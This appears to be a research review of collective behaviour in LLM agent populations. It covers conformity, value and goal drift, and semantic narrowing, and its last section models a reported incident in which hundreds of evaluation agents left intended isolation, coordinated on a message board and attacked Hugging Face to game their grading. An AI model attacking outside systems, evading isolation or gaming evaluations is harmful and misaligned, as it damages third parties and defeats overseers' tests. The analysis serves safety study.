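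In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (September 2025), Takata, Masumori and Ikegami placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a simulated grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could walk around and send messages to others nearby. The prompt set no task and offered no payment, but it told agents inside the bar whether the bar was comfortable or crowded. The bar counted as crowded once 12 agents were inside.

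In all ten runs, the number inside settled slightly above 12, so the bar was usually a little too full. Agents inside stayed where they were in 76.5% of their actions when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. The other 57.6% of actions in the crowded bar included steps within it as well as departures. Agents that had been inside for longer were less likely to leave.

Takata and colleagues compare this to people who settle for a good enough evening. The agents had usually gathered into groups before they entered, and their messages were very enthusiastic about company, so attraction to the crowd probably counteracted the discomfort. Some agents stayed outside to the end, and the population kept both kinds of behaviour for 1,000 steps. The strength of the discomfort and the threshold were both fixed, so the experiment can't show whether attendance would respond gradually to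 changes in either.

### Designing payments so that nobody is ignored

A designer can also introduce crowding costs on purpose. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, a theoretical paper from February 2026, model language models that run social media accounts and compete for attention. Each account m chooses how much weight, w, to give to the opinions of each of several human subpopulations. Its payoff is

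u = β_A a·w − β_I wᵀCw − β_D Σ w·wⱼ

The first term rewards weight on large groups, whose relative sizes are listed in a. The second penalises mixing groups that answer the same questions differently, as recorded in the matrix C. The third sums the account's overlap with every other account j and works like crowding. A platform sets the three β values through its rules for ranking and showing posts. These values are unrelated to conformity strength.

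Take 11 accounts and two groups that make up 80% and 20% of the public. With only two groups the second term is the same for every mixture, so it drops out. If all the accounts choose the same mixture, the weight on the smaller group is

½ − 0.3β_A/(10β_D)

With β_A = 1, this is 35% for β_D = 0.2 and 20% for β_D = 0.1. It reaches zero at β_D = 0.06, and below that every account ignores the smaller group, which the researchers call "political exclusion". They find that it can occur in equilibrium however well each model is aligned on its own, and that reasoning models such as Qwen3-4B-Thinking can make it worse. A platform can use their formula to find the values of β that would give every group some weight.

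The formula predicts where accounts would settle if they maximised this payoff. The Minority Game results are a reason to doubt that language models would do so, since copies of a model crowded together there even though this lowered their payoffs.

Accounts can also represent every group without having diverse goals. The equations imply that when every account gives some weight to every group, all the accounts choose the same mixture, except at a few special parameter values. In the 12–8 split, by contrast, each agent pursues a single option, and the agents differ in which one they pursue.

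## Whether assigned goals, values and topics stay diverse in long interaction

Most of the experiments so far recorded which option an agent picked from a short list. Other researchers have assigned agents values or goals and checked whether the agents still followed them after a long interaction. Some have assigned no goal and let agents talk about any topic.

### Personas with assigned values

Atif and colleagues placed each persona on two scales that social scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Each persona's positions came from a real survey respondent, who might be traditional on the first scale and balanced on the second. The persona also included the respondent's demographic details and a randomly chosen style of argument.

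The agents then talked in pairs for about ten turns at a time. Each agent had about six conversations with different partners and carried a summary of the earlier ones into the next. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts and judged where each agent stood. A "balanced" verdict counted as a departure from an assigned leaning under the strict measure but not under the lenient one.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at the outset, strict | Same, lenient | Drifted later, strict | Same, lenient |
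|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The mix of values in the population also shifted. Personas that were both traditional and survival-oriented made up 10.3% of the assigned profiles, but 18.4% of the final ones for GPT-4o, 37.2% for Gemini and 39.2% for Gemma. Atif and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction distorts the mix, but their drift rates are too low to explain much of the shift. Gemma's share grew by 29 percentage points although only 6.4% of its personas drifted, so most of the growth must already have been present in the first two conversations.

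Errors by the judge may explain part of this early failure. On 40 conversations, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If it consistently misjudged some kinds of persona, its scores would show many failures at the start and little drift later, because the same error would affect both the early and later scores.

The prompts also contributed. When the researchers left out the demographic details and kept only the assigned values, the share of faithful personas on the strict measure rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. Some of this improvement may have come from the test's 82 personas, which were spread evenly over the combinations of values and so included fewer that were balanced on both scales, a profile the models preserved poorly. With a persuasive style, the odds that a persona would fail to express its values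 were about five times as high for GPT-4o and more than three times as high for the other two models.

The low drift rates are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because Atif and colleagues compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two. Each agent had six conversations, so about a third of the material in the second measurement was also in the first, which dilutes any late change. Six conversations is also short compared with the hundreds of rounds in some other experiments.

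These populations lost their intended mix of values without collapsing. The share of personas balanced on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%, depending on the model, but several rare combinations became more common. Movement out of the middle can raise V. For example, if a quarter of a population is at −1 on one scale, half at 0 and a quarter at 1, V is 0.5. If half of the middle group then moves to −1, V rises to 0.69.

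### Inheriting a drifted objective

Menon and colleagues had newer models continue GPT-4o-mini's drifted trading record for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually moved further towards cutting emissions. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the profit goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. Since every model inherited the same 30-step record, the experiment can't show how often a drifted record keeps models from returning to the profit goal.

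In a second version, the instructions told the agent to cut emissions for 32 steps and then maximise profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and the ten steps after the switch, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models identified the right goal, but only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten steps. The others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited.

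The score measures what the portfolio contains, so an agent can adopt the right goal and still score badly because of its old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, since the prompt told agents to use the whole budget. When the prompt did not explicitly say that the budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini also failed to return fully in the first version of the test. Some of what looks like an inherited goal may therefore come from an unclear instruction about existing holdings.

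An agent's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, the same model ran throughout, but after 15 steps the researchers rewrote its system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of its input) to change its goal from profit to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though Claude's reasoning version usually switched. A population of agents like Qwen3-235B could keep its old goal long after its instructions changed, even if the agents ignored one another.

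Obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain which models resist drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it drifted after the handover. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user in that test but reliably adopted a rewritten system prompt. Drift also depended on the task. When Menon and colleagues repeated the handover in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, only Qwen3-235B remained noticeably off that goal.

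Because model families differ in how susceptible they are to drift, a shared record can increase dispersion in a mixed population. Suppose ten agents from several families start with a drift score of 0 and inherit the same drifted record. If five resist and five move to 0.8, V rises from 0 to 0.16. Ten copies of a susceptible model would drift together, and V would stay near zero. Menon and colleagues tested only one-way handovers between two agents, so it is unknown whether drift would keep spreading in a group whose members read one another's records.

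### Conversation without an objective

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave agents no task or reward. They told each of three agents that it existed in an infinite space without rules and could do anything it wanted, alone or with the others. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for 1,000 rounds, three times each. Most of the other tests lasted 200 rounds, and the study covered ten models.

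The researchers use "semantic collapse" to mean a narrowing of the range of meanings in a conversation, which is different from a fall in V. They measured it with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They made one embedding of everything the three agents wrote in each block of ten rounds, and compared blocks by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The distance is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for embeddings at right angles.

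Within-run diversity is the distance between a block and the first block of the same run. Cross-run diversity is the average distance between separate runs at the same point in time. Two other models judged 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances and tended to rate the closer pairs as more similar in meaning, so the distances reflect content.

Within-run diversity starts at zero and rises as the conversation moves away from its opening. In the long runs it then levelled off, and the average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was only 0.19. This alone doesn't prove that the conversations narrowed, because a group could move among many subjects that are all equally far from its starting point.

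Two other measures are more direct. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct meanings a sample of text contains. In samples of ten short passages, the score fell from 7.2 in the first third of a run to 7.0 in the last third. Kong and colleagues also used a topic model, which infers topics from words that tend to occur together. The effective number of topics in a ten-round block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. So the conversations narrowed, but "collapse" is a strong word for changes of this size.

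The difference between agents and people was larger. The researchers gave six questions from Reddit to groups of three agents and compared equal amounts of text from the agents and the Reddit threads. The average distance from the start was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for the models. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct meanings in a sample, was about 11 for people and five for the models in samples of 20 passages. Each Reddit thread had many more than three contributors, but a statistical adjustment for this left most of the gap in distance and about 70% of the gap in the Vendi score. A closer comparison would need three people who kept talking to one another for as long as the agents did.

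### One agent talking to itself

The researchers then removed the other agents. A single model that read only its own earlier output also moved away from its starting point early on and then slowed down, so this pattern doesn't require conformity to others. In a separate test, Kong and colleagues altered the internal activations of Llama 3 8B to reduce its tendency to agree with people by 58%. Groups of these less agreeable agents were no more diverse than groups of unaltered agents.

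The researchers' preferred explanation is that a model reinforces whatever already dominates its context. They fed conversations through Llama 3 8B and examined its attention heads, the components that select which earlier text to draw on. Some heads favoured whatever had most often followed a given word earlier in the conversation. In 61% of 759 such cases, that continuation was also the model's top prediction. Words that were rare early in a conversation also tended to vanish. After 200 rounds, 17% of them were still in use, compared with 92% of those that were common early on.

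This resembles Tanaka's model, in which each use of a label makes further uses more likely, but here an agent can also reinforce its own habits. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers didn't disable those heads to test whether the conversation would stay broader.

### Thirteen attempts to keep content diverse

Kong and colleagues tried 13 changes, but none reliably broadened the conversation while keeping it coherent. They varied the temperature, the length of replies, the prompts, the number of agents and the software that ran the conversation. They removed the agents' long-term memory, changed how agents retrieved memories, and made a model avoid wording close to recent messages. They also inserted unrelated text, mixed model families, used models with fewer safety restrictions, reduced agreeableness and trained a model to be diverse.

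Most conditions had only three runs, so the tests could easily have missed moderate effects. For example, moving Phi-4 agents to another framework, AutoGen, raised within-run diversity by 0.20, about as much as the average distance in the long runs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Groups of ten agents ran for only 30 rounds, so they provide little evidence about how large groups behave over time.

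Temperature had the most surprising effect. The table compares a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, with a temperature of 2.

| Model | Increase in vocabulary | Within-run diversity, 0 → 2 | Cross-run diversity, 0 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 36-fold | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.45 → 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini | 21-fold | 0.11 → 0.03 | 0.27 → 0.04 |

At a temperature of 2, the agents often produced strings of unrelated words, sometimes in several alphabets. An agent can't develop a subject from these, and one page of jumbled words means much the same as another. Each embedding also covers ten rounds of text, so random differences in wording probably average out. Similarly, random variation adds lasting dispersion in the selection model only if agents carry it forward.

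Separate runs still differed at a temperature of 0 because the software gave the agents different names in each run, which changed the prompts. The conversations then built on those small differences. Memory seems to preserve such differences, since GPT-4-mini runs were more alike without it.

Detailed instructions to be diverse could also reduce diversity. One prompt set up a brainstorming session in which the first agent proposed ideas, the second criticised them and the third kept separate lines of thought going. Diversity across runs fell in all four models that received this prompt, and the drop was significant in three, probably because every run began with the same long description of a research discussion.

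The diversity training rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for writing messages that differed from its recent messages, its early messages and the other agents' messages. Within-run diversity rose by 0.40, but most of that came from a jump near the start. When measured from the second block of ten rounds instead of the first, the increase was 0.09 and no longer significant. Cross-run diversity rose by 0.26 because each run had settled into its own repetitive nonsense. The training rewarded distance between texts, and the model increased that distance without producing more meaningful content.

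### When a mixture differs from copies

Kong and colleagues also put GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 into one conversation. Each run was about as diverse as those of single-model groups, but separate runs were slightly more alike. This small difference is uncertain because the comparison pooled the single-model groups, which differed among themselves. There is little sign that mixing models kept the conversation broader.

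Mixing had a much larger effect in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers connected 48 agents in random networks and asked them whether statements about medicines, such as what a drug treats, were correct. Over ten rounds, each agent read how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and answered again. All 15 models belonged to the Llama 3 family and had 8 billion parameters. One was a generalist, and the others had further training in fields such as clinical medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity and mathematics.

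Each agent also had a role, such as "chemist" or "storyteller", which its neighbours could see. In populations with specialists, the researchers assigned roles at random in half of the runs and matched them to each model's training in the other half.

When all 48 agents were copies of the generalist with the same role, they agreed completely from the first round. Giving the copies different roles made them change their answers more, but they mostly switched back and forth between answers. About 65% of the runs with different roles still began in full agreement.

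In populations that included specialists, about 70% of the agents on average gave the most common answer at the start, and that share rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. If all the dissenters in such a population gave the same other answer, and the two answers were coded as 1 and 0, V would fall from 0.21 to about 0.11. The mixed populations thus lost more diversity than the copies because they started with more, but they still ended less unanimous. Whether an agent's role matched its training made no detectable difference.

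The two-option model suggests why a mixture might matter in one experiment and not in the other. Mixing different language models widens the range of fixed leanings, and both options keep supporters if that range is wide compared with the pull of the majority. The medical questions had definite answers on which the specialists disagreed at the start, whereas an open conversation gave the language models no question to disagree about. However, some specialists may have disagreed only because their extra training had made them worse at medical questions, and ten rounds may have been too few for the populations to settle.

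To test how much detail a model of these populations needs, Savcisens and colleagues also predicted each agent's next answer from its current answer and the share of each answer in the whole population. Using these population shares reproduced the level of agreement slightly better than using the answers of the agent's neighbours, which supports the mean-field approach even on a network. Including an agent's identity made its individual answers easier to predict.

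### From topics and values to goals

Kong and colleagues' measures combine the text of all three agents, so they don't measure how far the agents differ from one another. Suppose one agent argues for building a dam, another argues against it and a third wants a smaller dam, and they repeat these positions for 1,000 rounds. Within-run diversity then stays near zero, although V never falls. If all three instead agree on everything and move together from dams to poetry to chess, within-run diversity is high and V is zero throughout. Agents that share a goal may also divide the work and write about different subjects.

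Stated values come closer to goals, but they can differ from both the values an agent was assigned and the way it acts. Atif and colleagues' agents often failed to express the values in their prompts, and Menon and colleagues' agents sometimes described the right goal while holding the wrong stocks. However, Arike and colleagues found that agents' stated goals closely tracked their trades, so a statement about the current task, checked against actions, is better evidence than a general opinion.

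None of these experiments varied what agents earned for pursuing one goal over another. Incentives could speed up the loss of diversity, as they may have done in Qian's game, or preserve diversity if the payoff for a goal falls as more agents pursue it. A direct test could give agents in one trading population different objectives, let them read one another's records, and score every agent's trades on a common scale in each round. V would be the variance of those scores. The same agents would also need to trade alone for the same length of time, since Kong and colleagues' conversations narrowed even when an agent talked only with itself.

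## A real case of mass switching: the July 2026 agent incident

In July 2026, hundreds of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs when the agents found one another and when they joined the attack.

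OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attack started, 533 agents had spent at least four hours on the board. More than 90% of those 533 took part in the attack, although some perhaps only briefly.

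Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had found their answers by another route and believed that an audit would check how, though OpenAI didn't run that audit. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grading worked. Most of them were therefore probably still trying to pass the test, as instructed, and attacking spread as a way to do that, so the incident is better evidence about the agents' strategies than about their goals.

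### A stable minority, then a surge

Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, works from METR's published timeline of 1,206 agents on the board. It gives the time at which 684 of them, or 57%, began attacking. (The investigation's own total is 688, and Graber couldn't identify the other four.)

For 32 hours, from the afternoon of 9 July to the evening of 10 July, between 20% and 24% of the agents on the board were attacking. On 11 July the share passed 50% at about 09:30 UTC and 85% at about 15:30, then levelled off near 92%. If attacking counts as 1 and not attacking as 0, V rose from 0.17 to its maximum of 0.25 and then fell to 0.08.

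The overall figure of 57% is much lower than 92% because many agents stopped running before the surge or early in it. Of the 502 agents whose runs had ended by about 11:10 on 11 July, 13% attacked, compared with 88% of the 704 that ran longer.

Agents made six discoveries that increased the attack's usefulness and posted them on the board. The first two came during the quiet period and left the share of attackers unchanged. The third came at about 04:40 on 11 July. Between 05:00 and 09:00, the number of agents joining each hour rose from 8 to 38, 74 and then 100.

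The record can't show whether the population would have switched back if the attack had become less useful. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, probably because an outside process stopped them.

### What each agent weighs

Graber describes the decision to join as a mean-field game, a mean-field model whose agents also look ahead. Each agent picks the best time to act given how it expects the population to behave. A solution is a course of events that the agents' best choices would produce.

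An agent in Graber's game already has its answer and can't change how it got that answer. If it doesn't join the attack, it scores 0 if there is an audit and 1 if there isn't. Joining might help it pass an audit, but someone might also catch and stop it, which would leave it with 0. Its decision whether to join depends on six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent's belief, as a probability, that there will be an audit |
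| η | the rate at which an attacker expects someone to catch and stop it |
| ψ | the rate at which an attacker expects to secure a pass for itself |
| a | the rate, per attacker, at which the attack produces a solution that works for everyone |
| ε | the weight, from 0 to 1, that an agent puts on the benefit to the group |
| M | the largest number of agents on the board at one time |

Over a short time, joining brings a gain of about π(ψ + εaM) per hour. The factor π is there because a solution is worth something only if there is an audit. The cost is about (1 − π)η, because an agent that gets caught loses only the score it would otherwise have had. Joining pays if

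π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η

which rearranges to

π > η/(η + ψ + εaM)

The more likely an agent thinks the audit is, the more reason it has to join. An agent that is certain there will be no audit already expects full marks, so joining would only add risk. Graber proves that if no agent's belief exceeds the threshold, nobody joins. If the agents' shared belief is above the threshold, agents that are present when the board is busiest gain by joining, even if nobody else has joined.

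In one of Graber's best-fitting versions, η and ψ are both 0.001 per hour, ε is 0.9 and a is 0.000001. The board held at most 572 agents at once, so εaM is about 0.0005 and the threshold is

0.001/(0.001 + 0.001 + 0.0005) = 0.40

An agent should therefore join if it thinks an audit is more than 40% likely. Graber chose these values to fit the timeline, and nobody has measured them. η is only the risk that agents perceived. OpenAI reports that it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, about a week after most of the attack was over.

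### How discoveries recruit the rest

Each discovery made it easier for an attacker to secure a pass, which raised ψ and lowered the threshold. If every discovery doubles ψ, six discoveries raise ψ from 0.001 to 0.064 and lower the threshold from 40% to 1.5%.

Graber lets beliefs vary between agents. If they all held the same belief, they would all cross the threshold together. In the version with the values above, he divides the population into nine equal groups, and his distribution gives them beliefs of about 0.3%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 53% and 99.9%. The table applies the formula to these groups.

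| Discoveries so far | Belief needed to join | Groups above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2 of 9 |
| 1 | 28% | 2 of 9 |
| 2 | 18% | 3 of 9 |
| 3 | 11% | 4 of 9 |
| 4 | 6% | 5 of 9 |
| 5 | 3% | 6 of 9 |
| 6 | 1.5% | 7 of 9 |

Two groups, or 22% of the agents, have a reason to attack from the start. They form a stable minority because the other agents' beliefs stay below the threshold until a discovery lowers it. Five more groups join as discoveries accumulate, and two never join.

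In Graber's full calculation, all five middle groups joined at the third discovery or later, which matches the quiet period better than the table does. Agents in that calculation know when the discoveries will come, so an agent whose belief is just above the threshold can gain by waiting for a better opportunity.

These beliefs look low, since Wijk and colleagues describe agents that widely expected an audit. But the fit constrains beliefs relative to risk more than it constrains the beliefs themselves. Doubling both η and every agent's odds of an audit, π/(1 − π), leaves the condition for joining unchanged. A population that was more confident of an audit and more afraid of being caught could therefore have behaved in much the same way.

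### Switching together without copying

In his last version, Graber sets a to 0, so an agent's prospects no longer depend on how many others attack, and the threshold becomes η/(η + ψ). The agents see each discovery when it appears but don't know when the next will come. The table compares this version with the record and with his first version, in which all agents shared one belief and there were no discoveries.

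| | Record | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Stable minority before the surge | 22% | none | 21% |
| Time when half of those present were attacking | 09:30 | 09:30 | 11:30 |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Share attacking after the surge | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Attackers' median remaining time on arrival, divided by non-attackers' | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

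So hundreds of agents can switch within hours without copying each other, just as people in a street open their umbrellas at about the same time when it starts to rain, even if they can't see each other. A person's threshold in Granovetter's crowd is the number of others who have already acted, while in Graber's last version it is a point on a signal that everyone can read. A count of how many have joined can look the same in both cases.

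In Graber's first version, influence even discourages agents from joining, because every new attacker brings a solution for everyone closer and gives the others more reason to wait. The population still switches suddenly because agents with the same belief cross the threshold together as the board fills up.

How to prevent a surge depends on its cause. If agents copy one another, stopping the first few or hiding how many have joined could keep the rest out. If they respond to a common signal, the rest would still have reason to join. Keeping the discoveries from spreading would help, as would raising the perceived risk η. With η at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the threshold in the earlier example starts at 87% and is still 13% after six discoveries.

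With a common signal, the size of each step also matters. In the last version, the same agents would have joined gradually if there had been many small discoveries. The surge was sudden partly because a few large discoveries came within half a day.

Graber's result shows that copying wasn't necessary, but not that it didn't happen. None of the versions he compares lets agents copy the decision to join, so the comparison isn't a fair test of imitation. Graber also gave the last version the times of the six discoveries. Its average error in the cumulative share of attackers was about half that of a plain S-shaped curve, but the curve didn't have this information. The figures for remaining time are better evidence because Graber never adjusted the model to match them. Agents with long runs were more likely to be present when the threshold fell.

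### Versions that failed

The first version got the timing of the surge and the total number of attackers about right, but none of the 3,454 parameter settings for which Graber found a solution produced a stable minority. The agents shared one belief, so too many joined in the same hour.

Graber then tried to include the discoveries in the model by assuming that they come faster when more agents are attacking. A single discovery typically arrived 11 hours after the surge it was supposed to cause, because no agents search until some are attacking. When the attackers' search improved their methods step by step, the delay was typically 20 hours. Agents that expected an improvement waited for others to produce it, so too few did the early work.

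Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding in the real population. Agents often shared results that didn't help their own task, and some risked failing their task to run experiments for the others. The delay in Graber's model may therefore come partly from its assumption that agents are more calculating than the real ones were.

This version did have two possible outcomes at 9% of the settings, depending on whether the calculation started with nobody or everybody attacking. Once under way, an attack can keep producing discoveries that make it worthwhile, even if the agents' belief in an audit was too weak to start it. But when Graber used shorter time steps, the solutions of this kind that resembled the incident either disappeared or stopped resembling it, so they aren't evidence that the real population was bistable.

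Taking the discovery times from the record corrected the timing and the final level of participation, but at least 260 agents still joined in one hour. Graber tried two ways to spread out the joining: letting agents learn of each discovery at different times, and varying their beliefs. Both widened the surge, but only varying beliefs produced a stable minority.

No version of the model matches both the 92% of agents attacking after the surge and the rest of the data. At about 22:00 on 11 July, 48 of the 565 agents on the board weren't attacking. Nine of them had attacked and then stopped, which can't happen in the model. The other 39 never attacked, which can happen in the model only if they doubted the audit. Some may have had other reasons, since Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

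### The few agents behind the discoveries

Graber's successful versions take the discoveries as given and explain only how the other agents responded. He estimates that about a dozen agents made the discoveries and directed others, and that around a hundred more reproduced the results and packaged them for the board. About 700 then used them.

A mean-field model treats agents as interchangeable, but the leading agents clearly weren't. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents randomly chosen by the investigators had received an assignment from it, either directly or through others. Another agent made both the first discovery and the third, which set off the surge. It made the first in response to a request on the board.

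A single post by one of these agents on the board could change what the attack was worth to everyone who read it, whereas the committed minorities in the naming games had to keep repeating their choice to one partner at a time. Graber suggests a model in which a few major players produce discoveries for a large population of minor ones, but he hasn't built it.

### Evidence that could separate a signal from imitation

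Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the grading, 25 as acting on an assignment and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers didn't check the labels closely. The counts fit the idea that agents responded to a common signal better than the idea that they imitated one another, but agents may also have learned from one another that the information was worth having. One agent mentioned the others in its reasoning, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

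Late arrivals don't settle the matter either, because the board already contained both the discoveries and a large majority of attackers when they first read it. Of the 163 agents that first read the board after the fifth discovery, 87% attacked, and half of those did so within about 20 minutes.

The timing of the surge also doesn't settle whether agents were copying each other or responding to a common signal. Joining rose after several of the discoveries and then faded, as expected with a common signal. But after the third discovery it kept rising for four hours, as it would if each new attacker led others to copy it. The rise would look similar if agents took different amounts of time to read the board and test the discovery.

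Shared training could also have made the agents respond alike. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model during a period when agents were already using an improvised message board. Copies of that model may have learned then to treat requests from other agents as part of the job. If so, their agreement came partly from training that predated the incident.

Graber asks for one more column in the published timeline, showing whether and when each agent first received an assignment from a coordinator. Researchers could then compare agents that arrived in the same hour and had the same time left. If those with assignments attacked earlier or more often, that would be evidence that coordinators influenced them, because a signal shared by all the agents can't explain the difference. The comparison would detect agents following instructions, but not agents copying what they saw others do.

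To detect copying, researchers would need to know what each agent had read before it joined. Some agents may have seen a discovery but few reports of others attacking, while others may have seen many such reports but no discovery. Researchers could also use the transcripts to test Graber's account of the agents' beliefs. He expects about a fifth of the agents to have been nearly certain of an audit and between a tenth and a fifth to have dismissed it. The early attackers should be among the most certain.

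To separate the two causes more cleanly, researchers could give agents a harmless task with a tempting shortcut, then independently vary whether an agent learns that the shortcut has improved and how many other agents it sees taking it. If agents respond only to the news about the shortcut, a common signal is enough to explain a surge. If they also switch when they see more agents taking an unchanged shortcut, they are following one another.
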